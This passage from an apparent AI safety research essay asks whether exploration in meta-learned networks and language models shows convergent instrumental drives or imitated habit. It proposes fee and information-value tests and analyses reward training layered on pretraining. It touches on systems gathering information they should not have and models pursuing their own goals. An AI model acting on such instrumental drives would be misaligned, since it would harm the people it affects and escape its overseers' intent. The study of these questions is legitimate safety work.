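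An ideal DPT network would never pull Wang and colleagues' informative arm, so a network that pulled it reliably would probably not be a DPT network. But it could still be an AD network whose source had learned to pull the arm. To establish where the behaviour came from, the investigator needs the training record or has to repeat the training with something changed.

### Which kind counts as evidence

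One position is that exploration is evidence of a convergent drive only if it was selected by returns. According to the drive argument, a tendency will appear because it is useful, even if nobody puts it there. When the training data contains recorded exploration, the data supplies the tendency. The exploration also depends on the data rather than on how useful it is. Networks trained on experts' trajectories had as much to gain from searching as AD networks, but mostly failed to improve.

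Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) support this position in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They argue that a model that chooses each output only to be the best available prediction, without trying to make later predictions easier, would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, similarly conclude that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. Most of those arguments, they note, involve a subroutine inside the imitator, so the disagreement is partly about whether training for prediction produces only a predictor.

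Others may reply that the origin is irrelevant if the behaviour is the same. A system that gathers information it should not have is equally troublesome to the people it affects whether it learned to do so from records or from reward. Omohundro's argument also does not depend on how a system works inside, and he applies it to both neural networks and theorem provers. If a network matched UCB after every possible record, knowing its origin would add nothing to an explanation of its behaviour.

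This reply is correct for a perfect copy. But researchers can compare real networks on only some records, and two networks that agree on those may differ on others, as AD and RL² did on the reversed bandit. Their training objectives constrain their behavior on different records, so how each network was trained is evidence about where they will differ.

A third position is that imitation can also produce these drives. Bostrom describes several ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. One is to ask what would be useful for most goals. Another is to consider what the agent inherited, since an AI made by copying a human brain might keep the human's motives. An agent that imitates selected agents could acquire their tendencies in a similar way. Training on returns selected A3C's behaviour, and an AD network trained on A3C's histories acquires that behaviour by imitation.

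The case is strongest for language models. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people plan far ahead, so a model that predicts human text well probably contains mechanisms for long-term planning, even if it uses them only to predict. People also seek information for many purposes and write about how and why they do it.

But inheritance depends on what the imitator copies. Zisman and colleagues' demonstrator explored by making random moves on a schedule the researchers set, so its imitators inherited no behavior that had been selected for its returns. Copying can also lose the conditions under which exploring made sense. For example, a language model rewarded for matching UCB's choices replaced UCB's formula with one that could ignore an arm forever. Bostrom urges caution even about copied brains, which are much closer copies of a person than a model of that person's writing is.

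He also lists inheritance separately from convergent reasons. An inherited tendency can make a system's behaviour predictable, but it isn't evidence that the tendency arose in that system because it was useful. Exploration selected by returns is the relevant evidence for the claim that training creates drives by itself, though such exploration may still be a habit. Inheritance matters at least as much for forecasting what language models will do, because these models begin by imitating people.

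### Changing what information is worth

Experimenters can separate habit from instrumental exploration by changing the value of information and checking whether the network's behavior changes. The two-armed example allows exact predictions. The record contains pulls of A but none of B. To charge for information about B, the experimenters announce a fee $c$ for its first pull.

With $n$ pulls left, an agent that tries B first collects 0.5 on average, pays the fee, and then averages 0.8 on each remaining pull. An agent that never tries B collects $0.6n$. The gain from trying B is therefore

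$$0.5 + 0.8(n-1) - c - 0.6n = 0.2n - 0.3 - c$$

With ten pulls left, trying B is worthwhile for any fee below 1.7. Each extra pull raises that limit by 0.2. With one pull left, trying B is a mistake even with no fee.

Posterior sampling takes the fee into account but sometimes pays too much. Half the time, it samples the task in which B pays 1 and acts as if that task were certain. In that task, B is the better choice for any fee below $0.4n$, which is 4 with ten pulls left, so posterior sampling pays fees between 1.7 and 4 half the time, even though they exceed the information's value. A copied UCB rule pays any fee because its formula doesn't include the fee.

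The experimenters can make the information useless by announcing that B always pays exactly 0.5. The expected reward of the first pull stays the same, but the pull no longer reveals anything. The table shows what each policy would do on its next pull.

| Condition | Copied UCB rule | Posterior sampling | Ideal return-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pulls left, no fee | Tries B | Tries B half the time | Tries B |
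| Ten pulls left, fee of 1 | Tries B | Tries B half the time | Tries B |
| Ten pulls left, fee of 2 | Tries B | Tries B half the time | Takes A |
| One pull left, no fee | Tries B | Tries B half the time | Takes A |
| Ten pulls left, B always pays 0.5 | Tries B | Takes A | Takes A |

The last column assumes that the fee, the number of pulls left and the announcement about B were part of the network's input and varied in training. A network that had always played ten free pulls would not have been trained to respond to a fee, so it might try B in every row. This would show that return training had produced a habit suited to the training conditions, not that the network's exploration was imitated.

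In Lange and Sprekeler's experiments, networks trained under different conditions largely explored when exploring was worthwhile, so selection had responded to the value of information. But the individual networks had not learned to respond to it themselves, since they failed to adapt to a new length of play.

A network trained under varied conditions could still have memorised what to do in each, so a stronger test would use combinations it had not seen in training. For example, experimenters could train it with fees of up to 3 and between two and ten pulls, then test it with 15 pulls, for which the limit is 2.7. At a fee of 2.2, a network that had learned how the value of information grows with time would pay, while one that had learned never to pay more than 1.7 would refuse.

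Even the uselessness test would not reveal where the exploration came from. An AD network could pass it if its source algorithm was Bayes-optimal and its training data covered enough conditions. Lampinen and colleagues' imitator already passes a simple version, since it experimented only on the variables that a cue marked as relevant. Changing the task tests whether exploration responds to the value of information. To find out what produced the exploration, experimenters could train two networks that differ only in whether early actions get credit for later rewards.

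If small networks fail these tests, that is only weak evidence against Bostrom's thesis, because the thesis concerns agents intelligent enough to recognise what would help them. He expects more intelligent agents to recognise this more often.

### Imitation followed by reward

Most large language models learn by imitation and then by reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe the leading models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. Hubinger and colleagues draw on a result by Korbak and colleagues about this kind of training. If training finds the optimum, the probability of a strategy $s$ becomes

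$$P_{\text{after}}(s) \;\propto\; P_{\text{before}}(s)\, e^{R(s)/\beta}$$

where $R(s)$ is the strategy's expected return and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Imitation supplies the starting probability, and reward multiplies it.

In the earlier example with two buttons, trying the uncertain button once and responding to the result earns 14.25 on average, while always pressing the safe button earns 10. Suppose a pretrained model uses only these two strategies and explores 2 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, reward training multiplies the odds of exploring by about 70, which raises exploration's share to 59 per cent. If training counted only the reward from the first press, exploring would earn 0.25 less than pressing the safe button, and its share would fall to about 1.6 per cent. A strategy the pretrained model never used would stay at zero in both cases.

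The evidence that reward training selects for exploration is therefore how exploration changes during that training, compared with a run that gives no credit for later rewards. The amount of exploration at the end is weak evidence, because the model could have learned most of it from human text. Reward training can also reduce exploration. Hubinger and colleagues note that models trained with reward often settle on one successful policy and stop trying others. Training on bandit rewards made one Qwen model greedier.

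It is also uncertain what kind of system reward training produces. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible, but far from certain, that the trained model is still a predictor, which now predicts the sort of author whose text would earn high reward. Alternatively, the model may come to choose its own actions partly with the planning machinery it had used to predict people. In the first case, the model explores because the author it predicts would explore. In the second, exploration could serve the model's own goals. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed how pretraining changes his argument about reward.

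The fee test could help if experimenters applied it to three versions of the same model: the pretrained one, one trained with credit for later rewards, and one trained without it. If the pretrained model would already pay a higher maximum fee when more pulls were left, it would have learned this from text. If only the version trained with credit for later rewards did this, those rewards would be the likely cause.
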